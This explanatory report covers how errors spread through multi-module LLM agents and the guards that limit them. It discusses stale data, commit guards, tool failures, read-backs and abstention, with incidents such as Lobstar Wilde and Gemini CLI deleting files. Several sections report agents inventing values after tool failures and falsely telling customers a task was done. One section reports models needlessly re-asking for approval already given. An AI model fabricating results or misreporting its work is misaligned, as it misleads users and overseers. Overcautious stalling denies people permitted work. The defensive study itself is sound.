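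As an invented example, suppose the receiver alone appears to have a 27 percent risk of error, which is −1 in log-odds. The exchange changes the receiver's log-odds of error by −1 if the sender was right and +2 if the sender was wrong. If the sender has a 10 percent risk of error, the weighted effect is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −0.7, and the receiver's risk falls to 15 percent. If the sender has a 40 percent risk, the weighted effect is +0.2, and the receiver's risk rises to 31 percent. The effect of a wrong sender can also be negative when the text shows the receiver rejecting a bad message. The method works through the trace in order, so each module's estimate feeds into the next.

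Ganguly and colleagues tested IE-Prop on systems of four modules answering school mathematics, medical and web-based questions. They measured how often IE-Prop gave a wrong final answer a higher risk than a right one, where guessing would score 0.5. On average, it scored about 0.05 higher than a method that used only the receiver's text. In sequential chains, carrying risk forward from earlier modules instead of using only each sender's local risk raised the score from 0.631 to 0.655.

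These gains are small, and the results varied widely. IE-Prop did little better than guessing with the smallest model on medical questions, but it reached 0.89 in one set of mathematics tests with the largest of the three models, which is still small at 4 billion parameters.

The method also detected errors that started with the receiver. In medical chains where the sender's answer was correct, it still separated right from wrong receiver answers with scores of 0.68 to 0.88, depending on the model. A check that only tests whether the incoming report is true would miss these errors. In the XYZ trade, the decision module could receive an accurate report and still draw an unjustified conclusion from it.

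IE-Prop can score a handoff only after the receiver has written its output. A harness could perhaps score a proposed order before sending it, but Ganguly and colleagues tested only finished runs. The method also needs training examples with known right and wrong outputs, which are easy to get for exam questions but much harder for investment decisions.

### How the layout changes the spread

Parallel modules can correct one another only if they do the same job. If three modules answer the same question independently, each with a 95 percent chance of being right, a majority vote is right with probability 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 + 0.95³, or about 0.99. If they handle three different parts of a task and the result needs all of them, the result is right with probability 0.95³, or about 0.86. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) makes this point about agents that split a task into branches.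 In a trading agent with one module each for news, prices and company filings, each module answers a different question, so there is no second answer to compare with any of theirs.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, compared ways of arranging modules by making one module faulty. They either rewrote its instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or inserted errors into its messages. One-way chains lost 23.7 percent of their performance, flat groups in which modules exchange messages lost 10.5 percent, and hierarchies lost 5.5 percent. The researchers attribute the hierarchies' smaller loss to the module at the top, which receives several versions of an answer and can reject the bad one.

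The comparison is biased towards hierarchies in two ways. Both hierarchical systems did all four kinds of task, but one of the two chains and one of the two flat systems only wrote code, which suffered most from errors. The faulty module in each hierarchy was a subordinate, never the judge or critic that produced the final result. The study used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old, so its ranking is more informative than its percentages.

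A faulty coordinator could do much more damage because its messages reach everyone. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models errors like an infection and finds that they saturate quickly in systems with a hub or many connections, and build up more slowly in decentralised ones. In its model, errors grow at first when

β × ρ > δ

Here β measures how readily an error crosses one connection in a round, and δ is the rate at which modules correct errors. The value ρ depends on the pattern of connections, and when every module has the same number of connections, ρ equals that number. Suppose there are five modules, with β = 0.1 and δ = 0.3. If each exchanges messages with the other four, β × ρ is 0.4, which is greater than δ, so errors spread. With only two neighbours each, β × ρ falls to 0.2 and errors die out.

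Removing connections also blocks useful corrections. Both *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* and *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) cite experiments in which moderately sparse layouts did best, because they limited errors while still letting good information through. In tests by Yu and colleagues where all the agents shared a false fact, accuracy with one model fell from 38 to 8 percent in a densely connected mesh, but only from 34 to 28 percent in a feedback loop.

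Debate among agents doesn't consistently beat a simple vote or asking one model several times, according to *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*. But Huang and colleagues found that inserting errors into one debate system improved its results on one task by up to 12.1 percent.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) present the largest comparison of layouts, covering 260 combinations of model, task and layout with the same computing budget for each layout. They report that independent modules amplify errors 17.2 times, and that a central coordinator limits this to 4.4 times. These figures should be read with caution because of the averages in the table.

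| Layout | Tasks solved | Reported error amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent modules, results joined together | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Modules that debate as equals | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Central coordinator | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Coordinator plus direct exchange | 45.2% | 5.1 |

The single agent failed 53.4 percent of the tasks, so no layout could fail twice as often. The independent modules failed 63.0 percent, about 1.2 times as many. More generally, *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) shows that if n modules make independent errors and all their results must be right, the whole system fails at most n times as often as one module. The figure of 17.2 instead measures the extra work caused by coordination failures, which Kim and colleagues estimated from the text the models produced. After they accounted for other differences between the layouts, this measure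 had no significant effect on success.

The independent layout joined the modules' answers without comparing them or taking a majority, so it couldn't remove errors and isn't a test of voting either. In the layouts where a coordinator or other modules reviewed the answers, Kim and colleagues found 22.7 percent fewer factual errors on average than with a single agent. A coordinator helped most with forgotten context, which fell from a baseline of 15.8–25.2 percent to 8.3 percent. It helped less with accumulated calculation errors, which fell from 20.9–24.1 percent to 18.3 percent. Ordinary code would check calculations better.

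The kind of task mattered more than the layout. On financial analysis, a coordinator with several modules raised the success rate from 34.9 to 63.1 percent, because the modules could study filings, news and operations at the same time. On a planning task where each step depended on the last, the single agent succeeded 56.8 percent of the time, while the multi-module layouts succeeded between 17.0 and 34.6 percent of the time. A trade involves both kinds of work. Several modules can usefully share the research, but dividing the dependent steps from analysis to order among them adds handoffs without adding an independent check.

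## Acting on data that has gone out of date

The fund in the XYZ trade spent $15,000 instead of $10,000 because 50 minutes passed between reading the price and using it.

In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) describe how an agent reads something in one step and acts on it in a later step, assuming that nothing has changed in between. Programmers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. The paper examines 66 ordinary tasks from an existing test set, such as banking, travel and office errands, each requiring at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, a later call relied on something that could have changed since an earlier call read it. This figure counts the tasks that contain the gap and doesn't measure how often anything changes during it.

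### How fast a fact goes stale

That depends on how often the fact changes and how long the agent takes. Suppose a fact changes at random moments, on average once every m minutes. The probability that it has changed at least once after t minutes is

1 − e^(−t/m)

If a fact changes every ten minutes on average, the probability that it is stale after four minutes is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33 percent. After the 50 minutes of the XYZ trade, the probability is over 99 percent. If an action depends on five such facts that change independently, the probability that at least one is stale after four minutes is about 86 percent.

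The formula can also be solved for an expiry time. If the builder accepts a 5 percent chance of staleness, the fact has to expire after −ln(0.95) × 10 minutes, or about 31 seconds.

Real changes are less regular than this. A price may hardly move all morning and then change many times in the minute after an announcement, so the formula overstates the risk in quiet periods and understates it in busy ones. Other changes, such as the end of a lock-up, happen on a known date. Many changes don't affect the action. If only one change in five matters, the 33 percent falls to about 8 percent.

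The gap between reading data and acting on it is unusually long in agents because a language model runs in between. Lilienthal and Hong measured an average gap of 1.7 seconds between two dependent tool calls in a simple chat task. When ordinary code ran both calls as one operation, the gap shrank to 0.07 seconds. Longer tasks have longer gaps. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent's unit of work lasts from seconds to minutes, whereas a typical database operation takes milliseconds. Waiting for a person's approval can add hours.

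*CoAgent* also contains a measured example in which two agents did their jobs but still left a bad result. A faulty update had put a bad version of the software on three services in a computing cluster. Agent A had to find and repair every affected service, while agent B had to make a trial copy of one of them for the next release. After A listed the services, B read the bad version number and, at 6.1 seconds, created a copy with that version. At 8.2 seconds, A repaired the three services on its list, which didn't include the copy. Both agents reported success, but the copy still had the bad version and was ready to receive live traffic.

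*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) formally defines this kind of error, which it calls stale generation. One agent reads a value, another agent writes a different value, and the first agent then commits a result based on the old one. A's repair fits the definition because its list was out of date when it acted. B's copy doesn't fit because the version number B had read was still current at 6.1 seconds and only changed afterwards. Rereading the number just before creating the copy would therefore not have helped B. Fresh data didn't help A either, because its closing check listed the copy but A judged it to be outside the assigned task.

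### Whether models notice that data is old

A model can't tell how much time has passed since its last message unless something in its input shows it. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models use that information. The researchers wrote conversations for 76 scenarios, ranging from stock prices to published regulations, and varied the time before the user's last question. Human annotators judged whether the agent should fetch the data again or answer from what it already had, and the researchers kept the cases with a clear verdict.

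The score averages how often a model fetched when people wanted it to and how often it refrained when they didn't, so a model that always fetches gets 50 percent, the same as guessing. None of the 18 models scored much above 55 percent without timestamps, and none scored above 65 percent with them. The timestamps mostly made models fetch more often, whether or not people wanted them to. A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had little effect. Detailed examples helped a few of the stronger models, and further training on such decisions greatly improved the small open models that Cheng and colleagues tried.

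Those models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones are better at finding out the time, but some then fail to use it. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, gave models a conversation about an appointment, such as a medical check-up, and had the user come back 30 or 120 days after the appointment to ask how to spend the evening. In 342 of 346 such answers, the model's written reasoning noted that the date had passed. In 116 of those 342, the model still told the user to get ready for the appointment.

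The error rate varied widely between models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made this error in 58 of 87 answers, while its successor, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, made it in none of 84. The contents of the prompt mattered just as much. In matched comparisons, stating the current date in the prompt cut the number of answers that treated the appointment as upcoming from 71 to 28 out of 118. Stating that the appointment date had passed cut it from 73 to 0 out of 123. Ordinary code can easily subtract one date from another, so the harness can do it every time instead of relying on the model to do the subtraction and act on the result.

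Facts can also go stale without any date to compare. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, built 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one obsolete without contradicting it. In one, a user who cycles to work every day later mentions a broken leg. The researchers then asked three kinds of question:

- whether the old fact still holds ("Does the user still commute by cycling?")
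- a request that takes the old fact for granted ("Since the user rides every day, plan the bike's maintenance")
- an ordinary request whose answer depends on the new fact ("Suggest a commute for this week")

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the general-purpose models tested, got 55.2 percent of the 1,200 questions right. Models sometimes recognised that a fact was outdated but didn't act on the new one. When both remarks were about the same fact, such as the user's home city, Qwen3.5-27B recognised the change in 76 percent of cases but applied it to an ordinary request in only 39 percent. Gemini recognised the change in 92 percent of cases and applied it in 71 percent, but was right only 30 percent of the time when the request was worded as if the old fact were still true.

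This last result is worrying for modular agents because a handoff usually presupposes the earlier findings. "Buy 500 XYZ" presupposes that the price and the outlook still hold, and the action module has even less reason to check this than Gemini had, because it never receives the report.

Storing the new fact in the agent's memory doesn't solve the problem either. Chao and colleagues examined LightMem, a system that saves and retrieves facts for a model. When requests assumed the old fact was still true, LightMem retrieved the new evidence for 77.5 percent of them, but the answer was still wrong in 99 percent of those cases. The researchers' own prototype checks old entries as soon as new information arrives and marks those that are no longer valid. This raised the overall score from 8.7 to 68.0 percent with the same small model. The researchers designed both the prototype and the test, so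 the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

Agents that operate software can also act on old values. In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) had agents book a clinic appointment and changed the clinic's location after the agents had seen it. The agents could have returned to the original page, which was still available. Claude Opus 5 booked correctly in 0 of 16 attempts when the confirmation step showed nothing extra. A reminder to check, with a link to the page, raised this to 2 of 16, and displaying the current location raised it to 15 of 16.

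The second task was to approve insurance claims under a limit that changed partway through. Opus 5 rechecked the limit without prompting and got all ten right. The smaller Claude Sonnet 5 got one of ten right, and nine of ten when the current policy appeared at the approval step, although that gain isn't statistically significant after correction for all the tests in the paper. So even a capable model may check in one task and not in another. If an action needs to reflect the current value, the harness should fetch that value and show it to the model, and code should check it again when the action takes effect.

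### Which changes should stop an action

A commit guard compares the proposed action with the state of the world at the moment the action takes effect. The simplest kind uses version numbers. Many databases keep a version number for each record and raise it whenever the record changes. The harness saves the number when it reads the record, and the database rejects the later write if the number has since changed.

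The drawback of checking version numbers is that many of the changes that raise them are harmless. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes an £80 refund when its limit is £100, then waits for approval. Any of four changes could raise a version number in the meantime. The refund is still fine if the customer's display name changes or the limit falls to £90, but the agent must not pay if the limit falls to £50 or another worker has already paid the refund.

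The ATR program stores the conditions that justify an action and rechecks the ones affected by a change. In its developers' tests, starting again after every version change prevented all the bad actions but also discarded all 84,000 good ones. ATR prevented the bad actions without discarding the good ones. The tests repeated 15 cases many times, using conditions the developers wrote, so they mainly show that the program follows its rules.

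### Three guards on the same changes

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, by Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), presents a more demanding test covering sixteen operations an agent might carry out on a company's computer systems, such as restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file or granting someone access. For each operation, the researchers paired changes that make the action unsafe with changes that leave it safe, and tried several guards on the same proposed actions.

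One operation promotes a snapshot, a saved copy of some data, to official use. The agent has seen that the snapshot passed validation and is at version 17. The table shows how three guards respond to a change just before the promotion. The any-change guard blocks the promotion if anything in the system has changed, the version guard blocks it if the snapshot's version has changed, and the condition guard blocks it if the snapshot no longer meets the stated requirements.

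| Change before the write | Any-change guard | Version guard | Condition guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The snapshot fails validation (version 18) | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| An audit field changes (version 18) | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| A monitoring note appears elsewhere (still version 17) | Blocks | Allows | Allows |

Zheng and colleagues then built the operations in PostgreSQL, a widely used database, and checked what it saved. A script supplied the proposals, which were always correct for the state the agent had seen, and a second program made its change at the worst possible moment. They tested each method on 3,520 decisions: 1,600 with a harmful change, 1,600 with a harmless change and 320 with no change.

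| Method | Harmful changes that got through | Harmless changes that caused a block |
|---|---|---|
| Write without checking | 100% | 0% |
| Check first, then write | 100% | 0% |
| Any-change guard | 0% | 100% |
| Version guard | 0% | 80% |
| Condition guard | 0% | 0% |

Checking the data before writing was no safer than not checking. Both were unsafe in 45.5 percent of decisions, the share in which a harmful change occurred. The check worked, but the data changed between the check and the write. The three guards avoid this because the database tests the condition and writes in a single step.

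The 80 percent figure also reflects the design of the test, in which four fifths of the harmless changes touched the record itself. The version guard blocked all of those and none of the others. In a real system, it would depend on how often people update records in ways that don't matter.

Checking right before the write is much safer than these forced races suggest. In another test, changes arrived at random while each agent paused for up to 0.3 seconds to "think". In the busiest setting, writing without a check was unsafe in 66.0 percent of attempts. Checking after the pause and then writing was unsafe in at most 0.2 percent of attempts in any setting, because only a fraction of a millisecond or so separated the check from the write. That result applies when code does the check. If the model fetches the current price and then reasons about it before sending the order, the pause comes after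 the check and the protection is largely lost.

False blocks also lowered completion rates in the tests with random changes. When sixteen programs were making changes, 70 percent of which were harmless, agents safely completed 77.8 percent of attempts under the condition guard, 33.5 percent under the version guard and 3.5 percent under the any-change guard. Each check took well under a millisecond, so speed is no reason to avoid any of the guards.

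An agent can also lock a record so that nobody else can change it until the agent has finished, though a trading agent can't lock a market price. Locking prevented unsafe writes too, but the locks lasted only for the database operation. In *CoAgent*'s tests, agents that held locks while they worked were only 1.04 times as fast as agents taking turns, and they often waited for each other indefinitely.

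### The model should not hold the version number

A version guard needs the version number of the data the agent read. The harness can record this number when it reads the data, or the model, which already has the number in its input, can include it in the proposed action. Zheng and colleagues compared the two methods on 3,456 proposals from three small models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. The guard allowed no unsafe writes when the harness supplied the number, but 4.9 percent of decisions led to an unsafe write when the model supplied it.

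The failures happen when a model miscopies the version number. Suppose the snapshot is at version 17 but the model writes 18. If the snapshot then fails validation, the record moves to version 18, which matches what the model wrote, so the guard allows the promotion.

Nearly all of the 4.9 percent came from Phi-4-mini, which wrote a wrong number in 43.7 percent of its proposals. The Qwen and Gemma models, including two with about 30 billion parameters, stayed at or below 1.1 percent, and a frontier model would probably copy the number almost perfectly. But having the harness hold the number removes the risk and has no drawback. The same applies to the time of a price or the amount the fund has approved.

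Zheng and colleagues also asked the models how confident they were, to see whether a system could use low confidence as a reason to check. The models gave 87 percent of their proposals a confidence in the top tenth of the scale, and their confidence separated safe from unsafe actions about as well as chance. The two larger models did no better, because the harmful change wasn't visible to the model and a more capable model would have no more information about it.

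A guard also has to report each block to the model, and the wording of that message affects how often the model repeats the blocked action. In cases where no second attempt was safe, the four small models tried the same action again after 48.2 percent of blocks when the message reported only a version change and included a possibly outdated copy of the data. Supplying the current data reduced this to 26.6 percent. Adding that a required condition had failed reduced it to 5.2 percent, and naming the condition and its current value reduced it to 1.6 percent. The guard would have to stop each of these repeated attempts too.

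### A condition covers only what it names

The condition guard's perfect score depends on a complete list of conditions. Zheng and colleagues tried five hazards that weren't on the list, and all five got past the guard in every trial. In one, somebody started using a file after the agent had found it unused but before the agent deleted it. In another, the approval for an access request expired. The others were a newer snapshot that someone had already promoted, a password change already in progress, and a used-up computing quota.

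The cruder guards did better here. The any-change guard and the version guard each blocked three of the five hazards, because those three changed the record that the agent was about to write. Neither caught the new use of the file or the exhausted quota, because the database kept those in other tables. A version guard therefore gives some protection against hazards that nobody thought of, but it also causes many false blocks. For an irreversible payment, a builder could reasonably combine condition checks with a version guard, refusing the payment if a condition fails and sending the proposal back to be checked again if the record has changed in any other way.

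Adding the missing condition isn't always enough. When the guard was changed to check for new uses of the file, it found those already saved, but in all 100 trials it missed one that another program was still saving. The deletion became safe only when both programs had to take the same lock before going ahead.

The problem is harder when the facts are in different systems. Lyu, Ren and colleagues tested a guard that checked only the order's version. When the refund limit changed in a separate policy record, all 100 invalid refunds went through. When the final step also checked the policy's version, it rejected all 100. This works only if the system that carries out the action can check the other record in the same step. A payment service usually can't do that for a fund's internal rules.

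The slippage limit in the XYZ trade is a condition guard, but it covers only movement since the quote, and the quote at 14:50 was already $15,000. The harness could have taken a maximum cost of $10,000 from the fund's rule, which would have stopped the order.

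## Acting on missing or incomplete data

Rechecking an old price doesn't help with a fact that is missing from the report, such as the date on which XYZ's lock-up ends.

Suppose the research module had looked for the date. It queries a calendar service for upcoming XYZ events, but the service's database is down, and the service returns an empty list instead of an error. The model has to write a report, so it writes "No major events are scheduled." An empty list can also mean that the search failed, but the report omits this possibility, and the decision module never receives the list.

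Other gaps need different remedies. Checking a list of required fields would reveal that a date was never looked up, and storing the date outside the conversation would preserve it if a summary left it out. If the model has the date in its input and buys anyway, code has to compare the date with the order.

### When a tool fails without an error

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested what a model does when a tool gives it nothing usable. Each question asked for an exact value, such as an account balance, that the model could get only from the tool, and the tool always failed. The researchers counted an answer as dishonest if it gave a value that the tool's result didn't support, or (rarely) if it refused for a made-up reason. With a typical business prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered dishonestly in 14.1 percent of 688 cases, but the rate depended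 heavily on how the tool failed.

| What the tool returned | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| Status "error" (server failure or timeout) | 0% |
| Status "ok", but cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| Status "ok", but an empty result | 8.1% |
| Status "ok", but without the needed field | 14.0% |
| Status "ok", but an outdated or unavailable value | 18.6% |
| Status "ok", but garbled text in place of the value | 23.3% |
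| Status "ok", but the value blanked out | 45.3% |

The figures for garbled and blanked-out values include answers that repeated the useless text as if it were the value. In a payment, this is less dangerous than inventing a value, because code would reject "[REDACTED]" as an amount but accept an invented balance of $4,182.30.

Agents can be more likely to give a wrong answer when a tool returns incomplete data than when it returns none. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents 30 tasks involving files, databases and web requests, and made one tool fail in each of 2,100 runs. When the tool denied access, the agents gave a wrong or unsupported answer in 15.3 percent of runs and reported the failure in 78.1 percent. When it returned a plausible part of the data, they gave a wrong or unsupported answer in 38.3 percent. In one run, an agent received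 half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750.

This may be consistent with the low rate for cut-off results in the table above, because the tools in that test stopped before the requested value and left an obvious gap, whereas half a sales table still adds up to a number. Kaynar and colleagues also varied only the content of the failure. Partial data led to fabricated answers in 35.2 percent of runs, compared with 19.8 percent for an empty result and 16.0 percent for an explicit refusal.

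More capable models had fewer problems overall but still fabricated answers when data was incomplete. DeepSeek-V4 did so in 5.5 percent of all runs, but in 27.2 percent of runs with partial data.

### Telling the model that it may fail

Telling a model to be honest helps only if the model notices that data is missing. When Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report unavailable data and never invent values, the fabrication rate fell from about 15 to 6 percent in cases where the agents were refused access to data. When the agents received partial data, the rate went from 38 to 40 percent.

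Sethi and colleagues got a much larger effect by requiring the model to state, on an extra line before each answer, whether retrieval was OK or FAILED. Dishonest answers fell from 14.1 to 0.87 percent. Telling the model to verify the result, without giving it a failure state to report, reduced them only to 6.5 percent. The researchers also read the standard prompts of nine frameworks for building agents and found that none included instructions for what to do when a tool fails. Adding the extra line to the prompt of one framework, CrewAI, cut dishonest answers from 28.3 to 6.1 percent.

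Code can also read the line. When the model wrote FAILED, the answer below it was honest more than 99 percent of the time. When it left the line out, it fabricated an answer in nearly half of cases, so a harness should treat a missing line as a failure. But every tool result in this test was unusable, so the test doesn't measure how often a model would write FAILED above good data. In a trading agent, that mistake would cause a false block.

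A safer approach is for the harness to detect the failure before the model reads the result. If the result is null, blanked out or missing a field, ordinary code can replace it with an explicit error. Sethi and colleagues suggest this but haven't tested it.

Partial data needs a check beyond comparing answers with tool results. Kaynar and colleagues added a monitoring model, along with code that compared each answer with the tool results and recalculated totals. This reduced fabrication from 17.3 to 10.8 percent across all faults, but only from 38.3 to 32.1 percent for partial data. A total calculated from half the rows agrees with the rows the agent received, so recalculating it doesn't reveal the error. A tool could expose the gap by returning the total number of matching rows along with the data.

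### Lobstar Wilde

In February 2026 an agent called Lobstar Wilde mistakenly gave a stranger about 52 million tokens instead of about $300 worth. No attacker had taken over the agent. Its developer, Nik Pash, explained the mistake under the name pashpashpash in a postmortem, *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*.

Pash ran the agent on OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model use tools and keep notes. He gave it an X account and a Solana blockchain wallet containing $50,000. Strangers then created a token named after the agent and put 5 percent of the supply in its wallet. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it to people who begged for money.

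Then the session crashed. The conversation contained a tool name longer than the model provider's 200-character limit, so the provider rejected every further request. OpenClaw normally prompts the model to save important facts to disk before it shortens a long conversation, but the crash didn't trigger that step. Pash had to start a new session.

The agent's files on disk survived, including its personality, list of tools and notes, but it lost its knowledge of the 5 percent holding because it had never written that down. Pash told the agent to catch up by reading its old conversations. It picked up its habit of buying tokens and giving them away, but did not learn that it already owned tens of millions of them.

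A user on X then asked for 4 SOL (Solana's currency), about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought roughly $300 worth of tokens and only then read its balance. It mistook the whole balance of 52 million tokens for the amount it had just bought and sent everything.

This case involved a single agent, but the move from its old session to the new one worked like a handoff between modules. The new session received a description of what to do without the facts that made it safe. The missing balance was on the blockchain the whole time, so the agent could have read it before buying.

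Some press reports attributed the transfer to a decimal error instead. *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation*, an AI-generated OECD entry on the case, attributes it to a misread request for a donation. Pash's account is more convincing because it explains why the agent sent its entire balance. A misplaced decimal point would have produced that exact amount only by coincidence.

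Reports put the value of the lost tokens at between $250,000 and $450,000, which is the number of tokens multiplied by a recent price. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, the recipient sold them within about fifteen minutes for around $40,000. Selling 5 percent of a token's supply at once pushes the price down, so Pash's agent probably couldn't have sold them for $450,000 either.

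### The check that would have stopped the transfer

Pash's own lesson is to check a balance before and after a transaction. As a rule that code can enforce, this becomes

tokens bought = balance after − balance before

tokens sent ≤ tokens bought

At the value Pash gives, $300 would have bought roughly 35,000 tokens. If the wallet held 52,000,000 before the purchase, it held about 52,035,000 afterwards. The difference is 35,000, so the code would have refused to send 52 million, even if the real cause had been a decimal error.

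The harness has to take the first balance reading itself and store it outside the conversation, where a crash can't erase it. If that reading is missing, the code must stop. Treating the missing balance as zero, as the agent did, would make the purchase look like 52,035,000 tokens.

The difference between the two readings is too large if somebody else sends tokens to the wallet between them. A stricter version of the rule would use the blockchain record of the purchase, which gives the exact amount bought. A simple cap on the value of any gift would also have worked here, but it needs a reliable price.

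### Facts that the agent has but doesn't use

Saving the balance to disk might not have been enough. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) tested whether agents act on facts from earlier sessions. In the hardest tasks, a user agreed to something, such as a partial refund, changed it in a later session, and then asked the agent to carry it out. One kind of memory searched old notes for those most similar to the current task. With GPT-4.1 mini, this memory retrieved the correct, updated value in 55 tasks, but the agent did not act on it in 25 of them (45 percent).

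That figure is probably a little high. The scoring program looked for the exact value in the agent's tool calls and sometimes missed it when the agent had written it in a different format. A person who checked 100 cases disagreed with the program on seven, all for this reason.

The records of these runs suggest that one reason was the search, which often returned the old and new values together with nothing to show which was newer. The agent then sometimes used the old value or asked the user. Agents whose memory replaced the old value when the new one arrived did better. Across three models and three kinds of task, they succeeded on 70 to 100 percent of the hardest tasks, compared with 30 to 95 percent for agents with the search-based memory.

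Some apparent failures may be good judgement. In a small extra test, Claude Opus 4.8 had the full record of earlier sessions but completed only 75 percent of the tasks that required that record, while Claude Sonnet 5 completed all of them. Opus quoted the agreed refund correctly but asked for a supervisor's confirmation, because its own earlier messages were the only source for the amount. That could well be the right decision for a real refund.

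A builder can't rely on either behaviour, so code still has to compare a remembered limit or balance with the payment.

### Reading back the result of an action

An agent can also lack information about what its own last action did. In July 2025 a product manager, Anuraag Gupta, asked Google's Gemini CLI, a coding assistant that runs commands on the user's computer, to rename a folder and move its contents into a new subfolder. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the assistant correctly explained that it couldn't rename the folder it was working in, and proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there. The command to create the folder failed, but the assistant went on as if it had worked.

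According to the database's own entry, *Incident 1178*, the moves reportedly overwrote all but one of the files. This fits how many move commands work. If the destination folder doesn't exist, the computer can treat the folder's name as a new filename, so each file moved replaces the one before.

In the output that Gupta published in *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, the assistant guessed, after the damage was done, that the command to create the folder had "likely failed silently". Listing the folder's contents before the first move would have shown whether the folder existed, with almost no effort.

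In what programmers call a read-back, the system reads the affected record after an action and compares it with the intended result. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, explain why checking that the record exists is not enough. An interrupted update can leave an invoice record with no amount, so a useful check looks for both the right invoice number and the right amount.

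The check also needs three possible answers: done, not done and unknown. Some systems take a moment to show a change, so a payment may have gone through even though the first check doesn't find it. If the agent then assumes the payment failed and tries again, it may pay twice. Mansoor and colleagues' method waits and checks again when the answer is unknown, and repeats the action only when the check shows that it didn't happen.

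Each attempt also carries the same idempotency key, a label that lets the receiving service recognise and ignore repeats. In simulated tests, this greatly reduced duplicate actions, and about as many tasks succeeded as before.

Checking the resulting state after an action helps most when the action has only partly worked. In *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), this check reduced false final reports by about 28 percentage points overall, and by about 52 points where a tool had completed only part of the work but reported that all of it was done. The 52-point figure comes from only 27 pairs of runs. One GPT model did not improve, because it already reported such results cautiously.

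A model that reads only the agent's account of its work is a poor substitute. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 1,730 failed customer-service tasks. In airline and retail tasks, the agent had told the customer that the job was done in 45 to 48 percent of the failures. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, it did so in only 3 percent. (There was only one such group of tasks, so something else about them may explain part of the difference.)

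Advani then asked five models to separate these false claims from real successes. The best score was 0.64, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The models tended to treat confident closing messages as evidence of success.

*StateAct* (2026) describes a design that avoids this. When the agent finishes, a separate checking module receives the original task and access to the saved result, but none of the agent's messages or reasons. It must find the file or record named in the task, and it rejects evidence from side files the agent created. For the XYZ purchase, such a module would read the wallet and the blockchain record, and would not receive the action module's message that the order had succeeded.

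### Stopping when something is missing

After sending a blockchain payment, an agent can confirm that the money has gone but can't get it back. If a fact it needs is missing, the agent therefore has to stop before it acts, which researchers call abstaining.

Models are worse at stopping when they should than at acting when they should. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) used 263 pairs of almost identical tasks, in which one task of each pair contained a reason to stop, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or conflicting records. On average, the 17 models tested acted correctly in 80.6 percent of the ordinary tasks and stopped correctly in 59.1 percent of the tasks with a reason to stop. They were no more likely to stop when a task would change something than when it only asked for information.

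When the reason to stop appeared only during the work, 74 percent of the failures came after a tool had returned that reason to the model. In some runs, the agent noticed the problem only after acting. For example, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. Newer models may do better, but Liu and colleagues found that being better at completing tasks didn't make models better at stopping when they should.

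A list of required fields, like SAGE-Fin's list of required evidence, moves part of this decision into code. Each field also needs a way to record a failed search, because otherwise the model has to invent a value or break the required format. For the lock-up, the options could be a date, "none found" if the search worked but found no lock-up, or "unknown" if the search failed. Code can then refuse any order with an unknown lock-up date, or send it to a person.

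Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, tested a checkpoint that runs before every tool call. It checks that all required fields are present, reads the current state up to five times if needed, and uses a separate model to judge whether the user has approved the action. They compared it with no policy and with written instructions to stop when required information or approval is missing. The first figure in each cell is the share of 120 hazardous tasks that the system blocked, and the second is the share of 24 safe tasks that it completed.

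| Model | No policy | Instructions only | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |

With written instructions, GPT-4o completed only one of 24 safe tasks because it kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. The checkpoint did better on both measures for most models, but with Llama it reduced the number of safe tasks completed from 22 to 18. With only 24 safe tasks, each one changes the completion rate by about four percentage points. The tasks also came from personnel and server administration, so the rates for payments could be quite different.

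Most orders in practice are safe, so unfinished safe orders matter more than they appear to in the table. If 5 of every 100 orders were hazardous, a system with the checkpoint's figures for GPT-4o would block four or five of them and leave about eight of the 95 safe orders unfinished. With the figures for Llama, it would leave about 24 safe orders unfinished.

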